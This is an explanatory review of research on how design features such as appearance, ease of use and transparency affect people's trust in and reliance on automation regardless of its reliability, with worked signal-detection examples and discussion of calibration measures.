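# Design Features That Shape Trust in Automation Independently of Reliability

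## Trust, reliance and the five design features

Trust in automation is a subject in human factors, which draws on psychology and engineering to study how people work with machines. Much of the research concerns how a machine's performance affects trust. People come to trust a machine that works and lose trust when it fails. But trust also varies with things that don't affect how often the machine is right. In *Decision support aids with anthropomorphic characteristics influence trust and performance* (Pak, Fink and colleagues, 2012), participants used a phone app that suggested an answer to each of 30 questions about managing diabetes. Some saw a smiling doctor beside the suggestion, and others saw a picture of gears. Both versions of the app were right on 20 of the 30 questions. Younger adults trusted the doctor version more, and both younger and older adults depended on it more, but they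 didn't get more answers right.

A design feature is a property of the interface, or of the way person and system interact, that can vary while the system's accuracy stays the same. Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir (2015), in *Trust in automation*, grouped five such features: appearance, ease of use, communication style, transparency and feedback, and level of control. The everyday word "trust" can mean either an opinion about a machine or a decision to use it, so explaining what these features do requires more precise terms.

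### Trust, reliance and reliability

The most common definition of trust comes from John Lee and Katrina See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), an earlier review with the same main title as Hoff and Bashir's. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Those conditions matter because someone who does not depend on a system for anything has no occasion to trust it.

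Reliance is what the person then does, such as accepting the system's advice or leaving it to run unchecked. Lee and See use a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape behaviour. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour, but reliance also depends on other factors, such as workload and confidence in one's own skill. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. In the diabetes study, older adults depended more on the doctor version than on the gears version, though they reported no more trust in it.

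Unlike Lee and See, Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, includes use of the automation in the definition of trust and allows either words or actions to measure it. For experiments on design, Lee and See's separation of trust from reliance seems safer, since a friendly face might change what people say about a system without changing how they use it, or the reverse.

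Reliability is how often the system is right or works as intended. Perceived reliability is how often the user believes it is right. Sheridan complains that researchers often confuse a machine's measurable trustworthiness with a particular user's trust in it, and proposes a list of properties that make a machine trustworthy. Freedom from error comes first, and later items include understandability and whether the automation tells the user what it will do next. Both look a lot like Hoff and Bashir's transparency, so at least one of the five features, transparency, may make a system more trustworthy as well as more trusted, even at a fixed error rate.

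Overtrust is trust above what the system's reliability warrants, and undertrust (Lee and See write "distrust") is trust below it. Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They illustrate undertrust with paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Although both errors can do harm, Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) report in *Trust in automated vehicles* that they still come across researchers who aim for as much trust as possible, whatever the technology can do.

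### Three routes to trust

A picture can affect trust even though it gives the user no information about the answers. Lee and See explain that people form trust from information in three ways, only one of which involves much reasoning.

On the analytic route, users work out what they stand to gain or lose by depending on the system. They may draw on its past performance, the process by which it reaches its answers, or the purpose its designers had in mind. Lee and See doubt that people usually do this, though a careful user roughly should, because it takes a lot of thought and even expert decision makers seldom compare all their options.

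The analogical route takes less effort. The user puts the system into a category and gives it the trust that members of the category usually get. Similarly, people trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the title. Reputation and hearsay also affect trust through this route. People respond more slowly to warnings from an alarm that often goes off for nothing. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this slowing, even though the alarm itself had not changed.

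Trust also develops through an affective route. When a system confirms or violates what the user half-consciously expects of it, the user responds emotionally, and that response changes trust. Lee and See hold that feeling influences reasoning more strongly than reasoning influences feeling. Even slight cues can matter. Between people, they include facial expression and the tone and rhythm of speech, and a breach of manners can damage trust. Lee and See also quote a plant operator who used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and who felt uncomfortable once computer control had removed those signs.

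Appearance and manner affect trust through the analogical and affective routes. A picture of a doctor wrongly suggests that the diabetes app belongs to the category of medical professionals, and a smile may produce a good feeling unrelated to the quality of the next answer. Lee and See warned that users might infer the wrong category from software's polite manner and form distorted expectations of what it can do.

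Much of the evidence for this account comes from outside automation. Lee and See rely on studies of patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, whose reasoning was intact but whose emotional responses were impaired. These patients did much worse than healthy people in a gambling task. The healthy players showed a bodily stress response and began to avoid the risky choices before they could say which ones were risky. These results are good evidence that emotion guides decisions under risk, but weaker evidence that it guides an operator's trust in a machine. Lee and See also warn that machines lack intentions and that trust between a person and a machine goes only one way.

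*More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021) offers more direct evidence because it concerns trust in a machine. In a laboratory, a humanoid household robot approached participants, who reported their anxiety and their trust. Anxiety accounted for part of the link between people's general inclination to trust automation and their initial trust in the robot. Participants reported their own anxiety, so this is a correlation. The paper also cites earlier work in which feelings influenced trust most at the start, and signs of performance became more important as people gained experience.

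### What makes trust appropriate

If both too much and too little trust cause harm, designers need a better goal than increasing trust. Lee and See describe three ways trust can fit or fail to fit a system.

Calibration is the match between the level of trust and what the system can do. Overtrust and undertrust are both failures of calibration.

Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If a user tries three decision aids that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time and ends up trusting them almost equally, resolution is poor, because a large range of capability has produced a small range of trust. The user might still be well calibrated for the middle aid.

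Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system (functional specificity) or a particular moment (temporal specificity). *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (Borg, 2024) gives a practical example of functional specificity. AI tools that tidy up existing code handle some kinds of flaw better than others, so a programmer who trusts the tool equally on all of them will go wrong on some. With temporal specificity, trust rises and falls as the system's capability changes from moment to moment. The diabetes app was wrong on questions 8 and 10 but right on question 9, so a user with perfect temporal specificity would have followed it only on question 9.

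How much people trust automation may not indicate how well their trust matches its capabilities. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, against 18.7% for the rest, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the circumstances. Whatever the explanation, a high score on a trust questionnaire does not show that someone has stopped noticing errors.

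### Hoff and Bashir's model

To update this picture, Hoff and Bashir systematically reviewed experiments published between January 2002 and June 2013. They included papers only if participants used an automated system to achieve a goal and the research measured a relationship between trust or trust-related behaviour and another variable. The resulting 101 papers contained 127 studies, which they sorted into three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on external circumstances (such as task difficulty, workload and risk) and on the user's internal state (such as mood, self-confidence and expertise). Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. Initial learned trust exists before first use and draws on the system's reputation and the user's experience with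 similar systems, while dynamic learned trust forms during use. Researchers still use these layers, and *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026) applies them to conversational AI.

In the model as described in *Creating Appropriate Trust for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ekman and Johansson, 2015), design features affect learned trust indirectly, by changing how well the user thinks the system performs. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) gives the same interpretation, in which appearance or communication style matters only to the extent that users perceive an effect on performance.

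This claim is hard to reconcile with Lee and See. If Hoff and Bashir are right, a smiling doctor should raise trust by raising perceived reliability, and an experiment that measures both should find that they rise together. If the affective route works as Lee and See describe, a user could know that the app is right two times in three and still feel more comfortable with the doctor. An experiment that asks only about trust cannot distinguish the two accounts.

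Borg also traces a loop in the model, in which trust affects how far the user relies on the system, reliance affects how well the task goes, and seeing the result alters the user's trust again. A feature that influences a user only at the outset can therefore have later effects, because it partly determines what evidence the user goes on to collect. A user put off by a clumsy screen on the first day may never find out that the system works. If they carry on, they will see it succeed and fail, and their first impression may count for less.

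Walker and colleagues object that the model does not clearly separate situational from learned trust, since people learn about a system in particular situations. Appearance poses a similar problem, because users can see what a system looks like before it has done anything, and its looks may already be shaping their expectations.

The five features themselves are easy to illustrate:

- **Appearance:** the diabetes app shows a doctor or a set of gears.
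- **Ease of use:** a driver can change the route on a navigation device with one tap, or has to hunt through menus.
- **Communication style:** a program words its advice as "You should definitely do this" or as "Perhaps you should do this", a contrast that Lee and See take from research on software with a personality.
- **Transparency and feedback:** a self-driving car shows the driver which vehicles and pedestrians it has detected, or shows only its speed.
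- **Level of control:** an aid suggests an action and waits for the user's approval, or acts by itself and reports afterwards.

### Better trust or only more of it

Using these features to raise trust does not necessarily help the user, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an aid gives 30 answers, 20 right and 10 wrong, and a user accepts 12 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. The designer adds a friendly face, and the user now accepts 16 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Reliance has risen by a third, but the share of accepted answers that are right is still two in three. If the designer had instead marked the aid's low-confidence answers, and the user had accepted 16 right answers and only 2 wrong ones, eight in nine of the accepted answers would have been right. A trust questionnaire might show the same rise in both cases.

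The friendly face may still be useful. In the diabetes study, people who worked without the app got only about half the questions right, so following an aid that is right two-thirds of the time would on average have helped them. When users undertrust a system, a feature that raises their trust in all its output improves their calibration, up to a point. The same feature worsens calibration on a less reliable system or among users who already trust the system too much. A fixed picture also looks the same beside right and wrong answers, so by itself it can't help users tell them apart, whereas a display of uncertainty or an explanation could. The question for each of the five features is therefore whether it improves calibration and helps people separate good output from bad, or only makes them trust all of it more.

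## Separating the effect of design from the effect of reliability

To test whether a picture of a smiling doctor changes trust, an experimenter has to hold the system's record of successes and failures constant. The basic experiment therefore gives all participants the same answers from the system, with the errors in the same places, and changes only the presentation. The diabetes study did this with its pictures of a doctor and of gears. If the experimenter randomly assigns participants to versions and one group trusts the system more than chance would explain, the picture caused the difference.

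Studies that isolate the effect of design need to match the order and kind of errors, as well as the overall percentage of right answers. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 papers on how people's trust comes to match a system's abilities. In one experiment they describe, people judged automation that had dropped from perfect to 80% reliability as less reliable than automation that had been at 80% all along. In another, the most recent events affected trust the most, and in a third, false alarms damaged trust more than misses did. Two aids that are each right 80% of the time could therefore earn different levels of trust just because one failed on the last three questions.

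A skin cancer experiment shows how much the choice of cases can affect trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions, each with an image of what had influenced the assessment. They introduced the system in five ways and used five sets of cases, on which its accuracy varied. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in people's case-by-case trust, and the introduction explained 5.4%. For the gap between trust and the system's actual performance, the figures were about 31% and 3%. Part of this larger difference may arise because each set had its own performance figures, so the same trust rating would be closer to some than to others. But even the first pair of figures suggests that an experimenter who let the cases differ between designs could easily mistake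 one effect for the other.

### Varying reliability as well

If a study tests only one level of reliability, average trust can show that a design raised trust but not that trust should have risen. Wischnewski and colleagues excluded from their survey any study that only compared trust with and without a feature such as an explanation, because nobody can judge whether an increase was appropriate without knowing what the system can do. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, endorse the stricter rule that researchers must vary how trustworthy the system is.

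A factorial experiment separates the two effects by testing every design at every level of reliability. Suppose people rate their trust from 0 to 100. With a plain screen, they give 70 to a system that is right 90% of the time and 50 to one that is right 60% of the time. With a friendly face on the screen, the ratings are 80 and 60. The face has a main effect of 10 points, which is its average effect across both levels of reliability. Reliability has a main effect of 20 points. There is no interaction, because the face adds the same amount to both systems.

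If a display of the system's uncertainty replaced the face, the ratings might become 80 for the good system and 40 for the poor one. Average trust would still be 60, so the display would have no main effect, and a researcher who looked only at the average would miss what it did. But the gap between the two systems would grow from 20 points to 40. This is an interaction, because the effect of the design depends on the system's reliability. In Lee and See's terms, the display would improve resolution.

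An interaction can also mean that a design feature makes users hardly distinguish a reliable system from a poor one. If a very charming face produced ratings of 80 for the reliable system and 75 for the poor one, the gap would have shrunk to 5 points. Some interactions come from the rating scale. If the reliable system already scores 97 out of 100 with the plain screen, the face can add at most 3 points to its rating but many more to the poor system's, whatever users feel.

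Even a helpful interaction between design and reliability only shows how much users trust each system as a whole. A user may rightly trust a system that is 90% accurate more than one that is 60% accurate and still not know which of its answers are wrong. To test whether users can tell right answers from wrong ones, researchers have to look at which answers they accept.

### Discrimination and acceptance shift

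Signal detection theory is a method for separating how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who check AI output for inaccuracy and unfairness. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used it to study how people take advice. It needs two numbers, the share of right advice that the user accepts and the share of wrong advice that the user accepts. Discrimination is the difference between them after a conversion called z:

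d' = z(acceptance when right) − z(acceptance when wrong)

The general readiness to accept advice is

c = −½ [z(acceptance when right) + z(acceptance when wrong)]

The conversion turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Fifty per cent becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The same change in percentage points produces a larger change in position near the ends of the scale. Going from 50% to 60% adds about 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% adds about 1.1.

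The bell curves come from a simple model of how people decide. Each piece of advice gives the user an impression of how sound it is. The impressions left by wrong advice form one bell curve, and those left by right advice form another with the same spread but usually a higher centre. The user accepts advice when the impression is above a threshold. d' is the distance between the centres of the two curves. If it is zero, the user can't tell right advice from wrong. c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two centres. A negative c means the user leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c towards rejecting it. An acceptance shift is a change in c while d' stays the same.

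In the previous section's made-up example, the friendly face raised acceptance from 60% to 80% for both right and wrong answers, so d' stayed at zero and only c changed. Marking the low-confidence answers led the user to accept 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, which gives a d' of about 1.68.

With small samples, z can be infinite. If an app is wrong on 10 questions and a participant rejects its advice on all 10, their acceptance rate for bad advice is 0%, which has no finite z. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measures how well people distinguish AI teammates from human ones, uses a common correction, adding 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, so that 0 out of 10 becomes 0.5 out of 11, or about 4.5%.

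### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an aid recommends one of two options for each of 100 decisions, such as whether a skin lesion is harmless or needs a biopsy. Because there are only two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice chooses the right answer. The table compares a baseline with two new designs.

| | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | d' | c | Correct decisions if the aid is right 80% of the time | Correct decisions if the aid is right 40% of the time |
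|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | −0.34 | 70 | 60 |
| Design A | 90% | 73% | 0.67 | −0.95 | 77.4 | 52.2 |
| Design B | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 86 | 78 |

The aid is right in 80 cases. Users of Design A accept 90% of that advice and so decide 72 cases correctly. In the other 20 cases, they reject 27% of the wrong advice, which adds 5.4 correct decisions, for a total of 77.4.

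Design A is a pure acceptance shift, meaning that users accept more of the aid's advice, right or wrong, and are no better at spotting errors. Compared with the baseline, they make 7.4 more correct decisions with the good aid and 7.8 fewer with the bad aid. With an aid that is right about 60.5% of the time, the baseline and Design A both lead to about 65 correct decisions. An experimenter who tested Design A with such an aid and recorded only accuracy would see no effect, although users had become much more willing to accept wrong advice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that measures of accuracy and agreement can miss a change in how much evidence people demand.

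Design B improves decisions with both aids because it improves discrimination. It is also the only one of the three that does better in both situations than a blanket policy of accepting or rejecting all the advice. Someone who accepted everything from the good aid would get 80 cases right, which is more than with Design A, and someone who rejected everything from the bad aid would get 60, the same as the baseline.

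These calculations assume that people accept the same shares of right and wrong advice from both aids. But users who kept seeing an aid fail would probably become more cautious. Wischnewski and colleagues found that people generally see more reliable systems as more trustworthy, though often not to the right degree. Experience might therefore limit the harm from Design A, at least for users who find out when the aid was wrong.

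The same logic applies when people can also do the task themselves. Berger and colleagues show that leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. They reanalysed ten datasets, with tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was right 77% of the time overall. When the AI's answer differed from their own, people switched to it in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. Those pooled rates correspond to a d' of only about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and also rejected too much of it. In the hotel review task, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51% of the time, barely above chance. Accepting more of the AI's answers would have helped them a good deal, even if they had become no better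 at spotting its errors.

### Where the comparison can mislead

Many experiments on design measure trust only with a questionnaire, but people's trust ratings are a weak guide to how much they depend on automation. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. In experiments that varied reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. If design features behave similarly, a feature could have a large effect on ratings and only a small effect on dependence. Dependence is also an imperfect measure of trust, because it varies with workload.

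Acceptance is an imperfect measure of reliance because a user can agree with an aid without relying on it. A person who ignores the aid and gets 75% of two-option questions right, regardless of whether the aid is right or wrong, will "accept" 75% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones. The resulting d' of 1.35 is impressive, but it comes entirely from the person's own knowledge. Berger and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. Random assignment also helps, because people's own knowledge should be about equal in the two groups, so a difference in d' between designs can be informative even if the level of d' is not.

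Transparency is harder to isolate because a confidence score, unlike a picture, adds information. Two groups that see the same sequence of answers then have different evidence about those answers, so even perfectly rational users would respond differently. The experiment still measures the effect of the display, but it doesn't separate the effect of the information from the effect of appearing open. One way to separate them is to add a placebo. In one condition of the hotel review study in Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, people saw the AI's verdict with a random heatmap, which seemed to highlight the important words but had no connection with the AI's reasons. If a random heatmap raised acceptance as much as a real one, the information would probably not be the cause.

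Ease of use can interfere with reliability more directly. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time, but its screen is so clumsy that users misread one recommendation in ten. On a two-option task, the recommendation they think they received is right only 74% of the time (72% from right answers read correctly, plus 2% from wrong answers reversed by misreading). The misreadings make the person and the software less reliable together, even though the software's own reliability hasn't changed. If these users trust the aid less, they may be responding sensibly to worse results. This problem matters for any experiment on ease of use, including the driving-simulator study in the next section. Researchers can check for it by recording slips and the time people take.

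A single trust score also doesn't show which belief has changed. A friendly face might persuade people that the system performs well, or only that its makers mean well. Many questionnaires have separate items on performance, process and purpose, but Wischnewski and colleagues found that few papers analyse them separately. Two papers that did so found that the same intervention affected these beliefs differently. But asking more questions may not solve the problem. Ventura and colleagues asked people to rate each prediction's trustworthiness and accuracy, and their own trust in it, and the correlations between the three ratings ranged from .87 to .93. This complicates the test of Hoff and Bashir's model, because if trust and perceived reliability rise together, the model may be right, or people may be giving one general opinion several times.

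### How researchers measure calibration

Wischnewski and colleagues found three ways of measuring calibration. The most common compares trust ratings of a reliable and an unreliable system, and counts trust as calibrated if the reliable system scores higher. This measure is only relative, so people who gave 95 out of 100 to a good system and 85 to a terrible one would count as calibrated, although they overtrusted the terrible one.

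Other researchers correlate trust with reliability as reliability changes. A high correlation shows that trust rises and falls with reliability, but people might still overreact or underreact to each change.

The remaining approach is to calculate the ideal behaviour in advance and measure how far people depart from it. In one experiment, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the experimenters could calculate how many images it was best to delegate. In one condition, delegating 18 counted as overtrust and delegating 10 as undertrust. This gives an absolute standard, but someone who delegated 18 might just have wanted less work.

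Most of this research relies on self-reported trust. In Mehrotra and colleagues' review, nearly 40% of papers compared self-reported trust with the system's capability, about 26% used behaviour and nearly 20% used both. The rest had no user study. Mehrotra and colleagues doubt that a trust rating can be compared directly with a fixed reliability figure, partly because a system's appearance may influence the rating. This is a serious weakness for research on design features, which often studies the effect of appearance.

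Studies of AI advice rely more on behaviour, but they differ in which behaviour they count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 such studies, chosen because they objectively measured whether people relied on the right advice. Ten took what the paper calls the traditional view, which counts both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice as appropriate. This view gives people credit for agreeing with right advice even if they already had the same answer. Another ten looked at whether people changed a wrong answer after right advice and kept a right answer after wrong advice. The other two examined whether the AI's influence on people was beneficial or harmful.

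The choice of measure can determine whether a design looks successful. Sixteen of the 22 studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, which rose under Design A in the worked example even though discrimination did not improve. Thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. A warning so alarming that users rejected everything would reduce over-reliance to zero, and the harm would appear only in the measure of under-reliance. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns lawyers' use of AI, recommends measuring both how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output, and these two rates are enough to calculate d' and c.

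Measuring reliance can also change it. To learn whether people switched answers, researchers have to ask for an answer before showing the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies did so at least some of the time. But Ventura and colleagues cite earlier work in which making people commit to an answer first reduced over-reliance. A design may therefore lead to less over-reliance in the laboratory than in an app that shows its recommendation straight away.

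### The dispute over calibrated trust

Researchers also disagree about what calibrated trust is. For Mehrotra and colleagues, trust is calibrated when people's belief about a system has come to match its actual trustworthiness through repeated use, and warranted when that trustworthiness caused the trust. Trust can therefore be at the right level without being warranted. If people undertrust a good medical app and a smiling doctor raises their trust to the right level, the trust is unwarranted because the app's quality didn't cause it. If an update later makes the app worse, the doctor's smile won't change, and people may trust the app too much. Wischnewski and colleagues likewise class trust that comes from human-like looks or reputation as unwarranted, because neither affects how reliable the system is.

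Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, try to identify the right level of trust from questionnaire scores alone. They showed 938 people short videos about facial recognition, used either by police or for payments, and asked how much they trusted the technology. They treat moderate to fairly high trust as desirable and complete trust as a sign of possible overtrust. They intend this as a first check before people use a system, and say that the context matters. But they did not measure how well either technology worked. Without that, it is hard to see why any score should count as the right one, because moderate trust is too much for a system that usually fails and too little for one that almost never does.

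Comparing trust with a measure of capability also has problems. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a tool that estimates a user's trust and an AI system's capability as separate numbers and treats the difference as miscalibration. Its logs showed undertrust at the start of every session, before the user and the system had interacted. The tool itself produced this result, because the two numbers didn't measure comparable things. *CRiDiT* proposes comparing the evidence behind the numbers instead. *From Process to Evidence* leaves trust out of its definition of calibration and calls a lawyer well calibrated when confidence in a tool matches what the tool can do.

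Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, make the more basic objection that calibration makes sense only if there is a known right answer, a stable standard for judging the system and a settled question. Their example is a hiker at a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly says that the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The advice was right and the hiker trusted it, but path length was perhaps the wrong thing to ask about. Benk and Sokol argue that a better mathematical definition, such as one that compares people with an ideal decision maker, would not solve the problem, because it works only once someone has settled what the options are and how much each outcome is worth.

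They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and the standard experiments on design features mostly use such problems. The diabetes questions had right answers, and so do the 100 decisions in the worked example. The objection is stronger when someone asks a chatbot whether to change careers. A warm voice may make the advice more persuasive, but nobody can calculate d' without first deciding which advice was right.

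## Interface looks and ease of use as signs of competence

Appearance and ease of use are the first two of Hoff and Bashir's design features, and researchers explain their effect on trust in much the same way. A person trying out a new decision aid can see at once whether the screen looks good and learns within a few minutes whether the buttons work, but can't see how its makers tested it or how often it will be wrong. Researchers suggest that people therefore treat a good-looking, easy-to-use interface as a sign that the aid is well tested and reliable.

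### From a glance to a judgement

People form first impressions of a screen very fast. Lindgaard, Dudek and colleagues (2011), in *An exploration of relations between visual appeal, trustworthiness and perceived usability*, showed people website homepages for 50 milliseconds and collected judgements of how appealing, usable and trustworthy the pages were. Visual appeal largely drove all three judgements. The pattern held when different people made each kind of judgement, so it can't come only from individuals who like a page and then rate it highly on everything.

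There are two main accounts of how such an impression spreads to other qualities. One is the halo effect, in which a favourable impression affects how people judge unrelated qualities. The impression can also come from something non-visual, such as *warm-glow*, the satisfaction of having done some good. *How Warm-Glow Alters the Usability of Technology* (2025) found that warm-glow affected how effective, efficient and satisfying people thought a technology was to use.

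The other account is processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes something in. People notice that a page feels easy but not why, and may attribute the ease to the quality of its content. Using ratings of 119 screenshots of real websites, Tuch, Presslaber and colleagues found that visual complexity and resemblance to a typical website affected ratings of a page's beauty within 50 milliseconds. That fits the fluency account, since simple and familiar pages should be easier to take in, but participants rated beauty rather than trust. An experiment that makes a screen prettier and tidier at the same time can't distinguish fluency from a halo effect. A beautiful screen that takes effort to read would be a better test, because it should benefit from a halo but not from fluency.

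Users may infer from a carefully designed screen that the designers probably took as much care over the parts they can't see. Few people would spell this reasoning out. In Lee and See's terms, it is closer to the analogical route, since the user places the system in the category of professional products.

A user who infers from the interface that a system is competent has a reason to trust it, as in Hoff and Bashir's model. Through Lee and See's affective route, a pleasant screen could raise trust without that inference.

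### Beautiful cash machines

The idea that beauty affects judgements of function entered computing research through a 1995 study of cash machine layouts by Masaaki Kurosu and Kaori Kashimura. They asked 26 people to arrange the same set of screen elements into a layout, and had 252 others rate the results. *Exploring the Boundary Conditions of the Effect of Aesthetics on Perceived Usability* reports that ratings of beauty and apparent ease of use were strongly correlated (r = .59). Apparent ease of use was much less closely related to the features that the layouts' creators had included to make them easy to use than it was to beauty.

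Tractinsky, Katz and Ikar (2000), in *What is beautiful is usable*, asked whether the link would hold in actual use. They had 132 engineering students rate nine of the layouts for beauty, ease of use and amount of information. Each student then did 11 tasks, such as withdrawing cash, on a layout that they had rated high, middling or low for beauty. For half of the students, the machine paused for an extra nine seconds per task on average, and some buttons did nothing the first time. Tasks took 37.5 seconds on this machine and 23.5 seconds on the other.

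Afterwards the students rated the beautiful machines as easier to use. Their ratings did not differ significantly according to whether the machine had actually been awkward to use, even though the experimenters had told everyone to work as quickly as possible.

Tractinsky and colleagues offered three explanations, but their experiment could not distinguish between them. People may hold a stereotype that a product with one good feature has others. Their first impression may affect their later judgments through a halo effect. Or a beautiful screen may put people in a better mood, which improves their opinion of everything.

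Tractinsky and colleagues borrowed the first two explanations from research on physically attractive people, to whom others tend to attribute good qualities. A review they cite found that attractiveness strongly affects judgements of social competence, has a weaker effect on judgements of intellectual competence, and does not affect judgements of integrity. Similarly, the students' ratings of how much information a cash machine screen contained were only weakly related to its beauty. A good-looking interface might therefore improve some beliefs about a system without changing others.

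The experiment is weaker than its fame suggests. The students' own ratings decided which layouts they used, so those in the high-beauty group started with a machine they already thought easy to use (about 7 out of 10, against 3 to 4 in the low-beauty group). Tractinsky and colleagues adjusted for this, but adjusting for a single, noisy rating usually leaves some of the original difference in place. They were also surprised that ratings of beauty fell after use in the high group and rose in the other two, and suggested that people grow fond of a system they have to work with. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because a layout picked for its extreme first rating will tend to get a less extreme second one. The students rated usability and satisfaction, but not trust.

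Later results are mixed. *Exploring the Boundary Conditions* describes an online-shop experiment in which looks did not affect how easy people expected the shop to be to use, but people rated a frustrating shop as less beautiful after using it. In the paper's own four-day experiment, looks did not change usability ratings at all. The paper raises the possibility that earlier correlations between looks and usability ratings came partly from people who give high or low marks on every scale. People's general opinions can also affect how they experience what is on the screen. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) found that people who strongly agreed that AI is helpful were slightly more comfortable reading an AI writing tool's text.

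### Why websites get judged by their looks

Research on websites connects looks with trust more directly. For *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (2002), Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues had 2,684 people each compare two live websites on a similar topic and say which was more believable and why. Participants mentioned the site's visual design in 46.1% of comments, more than any other subject. They mentioned accuracy of information in 14.3% and privacy policies in fewer than 1%, although people in an earlier national poll had called a privacy policy vital.

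Comments show what people noticed and could put into words, which may not be what changed their minds. "Design look" was also a very broad category, covering layout, typography and colour, so it was likely to rank near the top. Fogg and colleagues add that participants took part to earn a donation for a charity and had no personal stake in the answers. People with little motivation to think hard tend to rely on surface cues, so someone researching a relative's illness might behave differently.

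Comments about looks were more common than average on finance sites (54.6%), and comments about accuracy were less common (8.0%). Fogg and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known enough about finance to judge the information. In a parallel study, 15 health and finance experts reviewed the same sites in their fields and cared far less about looks and more about the quality of the information. People seem to judge by appearance when they can't check anything better.

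Fogg, in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, proposes that people's judgement of a website's credibility depends on which elements they notice and how they then interpret them. Everyone notices the colours, but a statement about error rates on the fourth page has no effect on someone who never gets there.

### Ease of use and acceptance

Research on ease of use developed separately from research on interface looks. In 1989 the information systems researcher Fred Davis proposed what became known as the technology acceptance model, in which people's willingness to use a system depends on how useful and how easy to use they think it is. Ease also has an indirect effect, because people tend to see an easier system as more useful.

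Davis's model was about acceptance and did not originally include trust, but later researchers have connected the two. *Designing Trustworthy User Interfaces* (Zieglmeier and Lehene, 2021) reviewed about 200 papers and listed usability among 13 factors that make an interface seem trustworthy, citing evidence on ease of use, ease of navigation and how quickly people can learn the system.

Acceptance of a system is poor evidence of trust in it. People may use an easier system more because it saves them effort, without trusting it more. An experimenter who makes an aid easier to use therefore has to measure trust separately.

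Zieglmeier and Lehene also ran a small test in which twelve people tried two versions of a dashboard that recorded who had accessed their data. One version had legible buttons, consistent colours, a description of its functions and a friendlier tone, and the other lacked these features. On a seven-point scale, the median rating for ease of use was 6.5 for the better version and 4 for the worse. Participants also rated their agreement with a statement about believing the system's advice without knowing that it was correct. Those ratings were 5.5 for the better version and 3 for the worse.

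The second difference is the worrying one, because nothing about the better version gave people grounds to believe unverified advice. But everyone saw the better version first, which may have made the other look worse, and the two differed in so many ways that ease of use might not be the cause. The dashboard also displayed data without giving advice, so people were guessing how they would react to advice and had no chance to see it get something wrong.

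### Attractive navigation systems that make mistakes

Unlike with a website, users often find out when automation fails. A driver who follows a wrong instruction, for example, ends up on the wrong street. Weinstock, Oron-Gilad and Parmet (2012), in *The effect of system aesthetics on trust, cooperation, satisfaction and annoyance*, tested whether an attractive display could make users react less negatively to such errors. Participants used an in-car navigation system that was right either 100% or 85% of the time, with either an attractive or a plain display.

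Errors lowered people's trust, satisfaction and sense of cooperating with the system, whichever display they used. Annoyance was the only exception, as accuracy affected it with the attractive display but not with the plain one. Perhaps people expect more of an attractive system and resent its mistakes more. Or the plain display may already have been irritating enough that errors added little.

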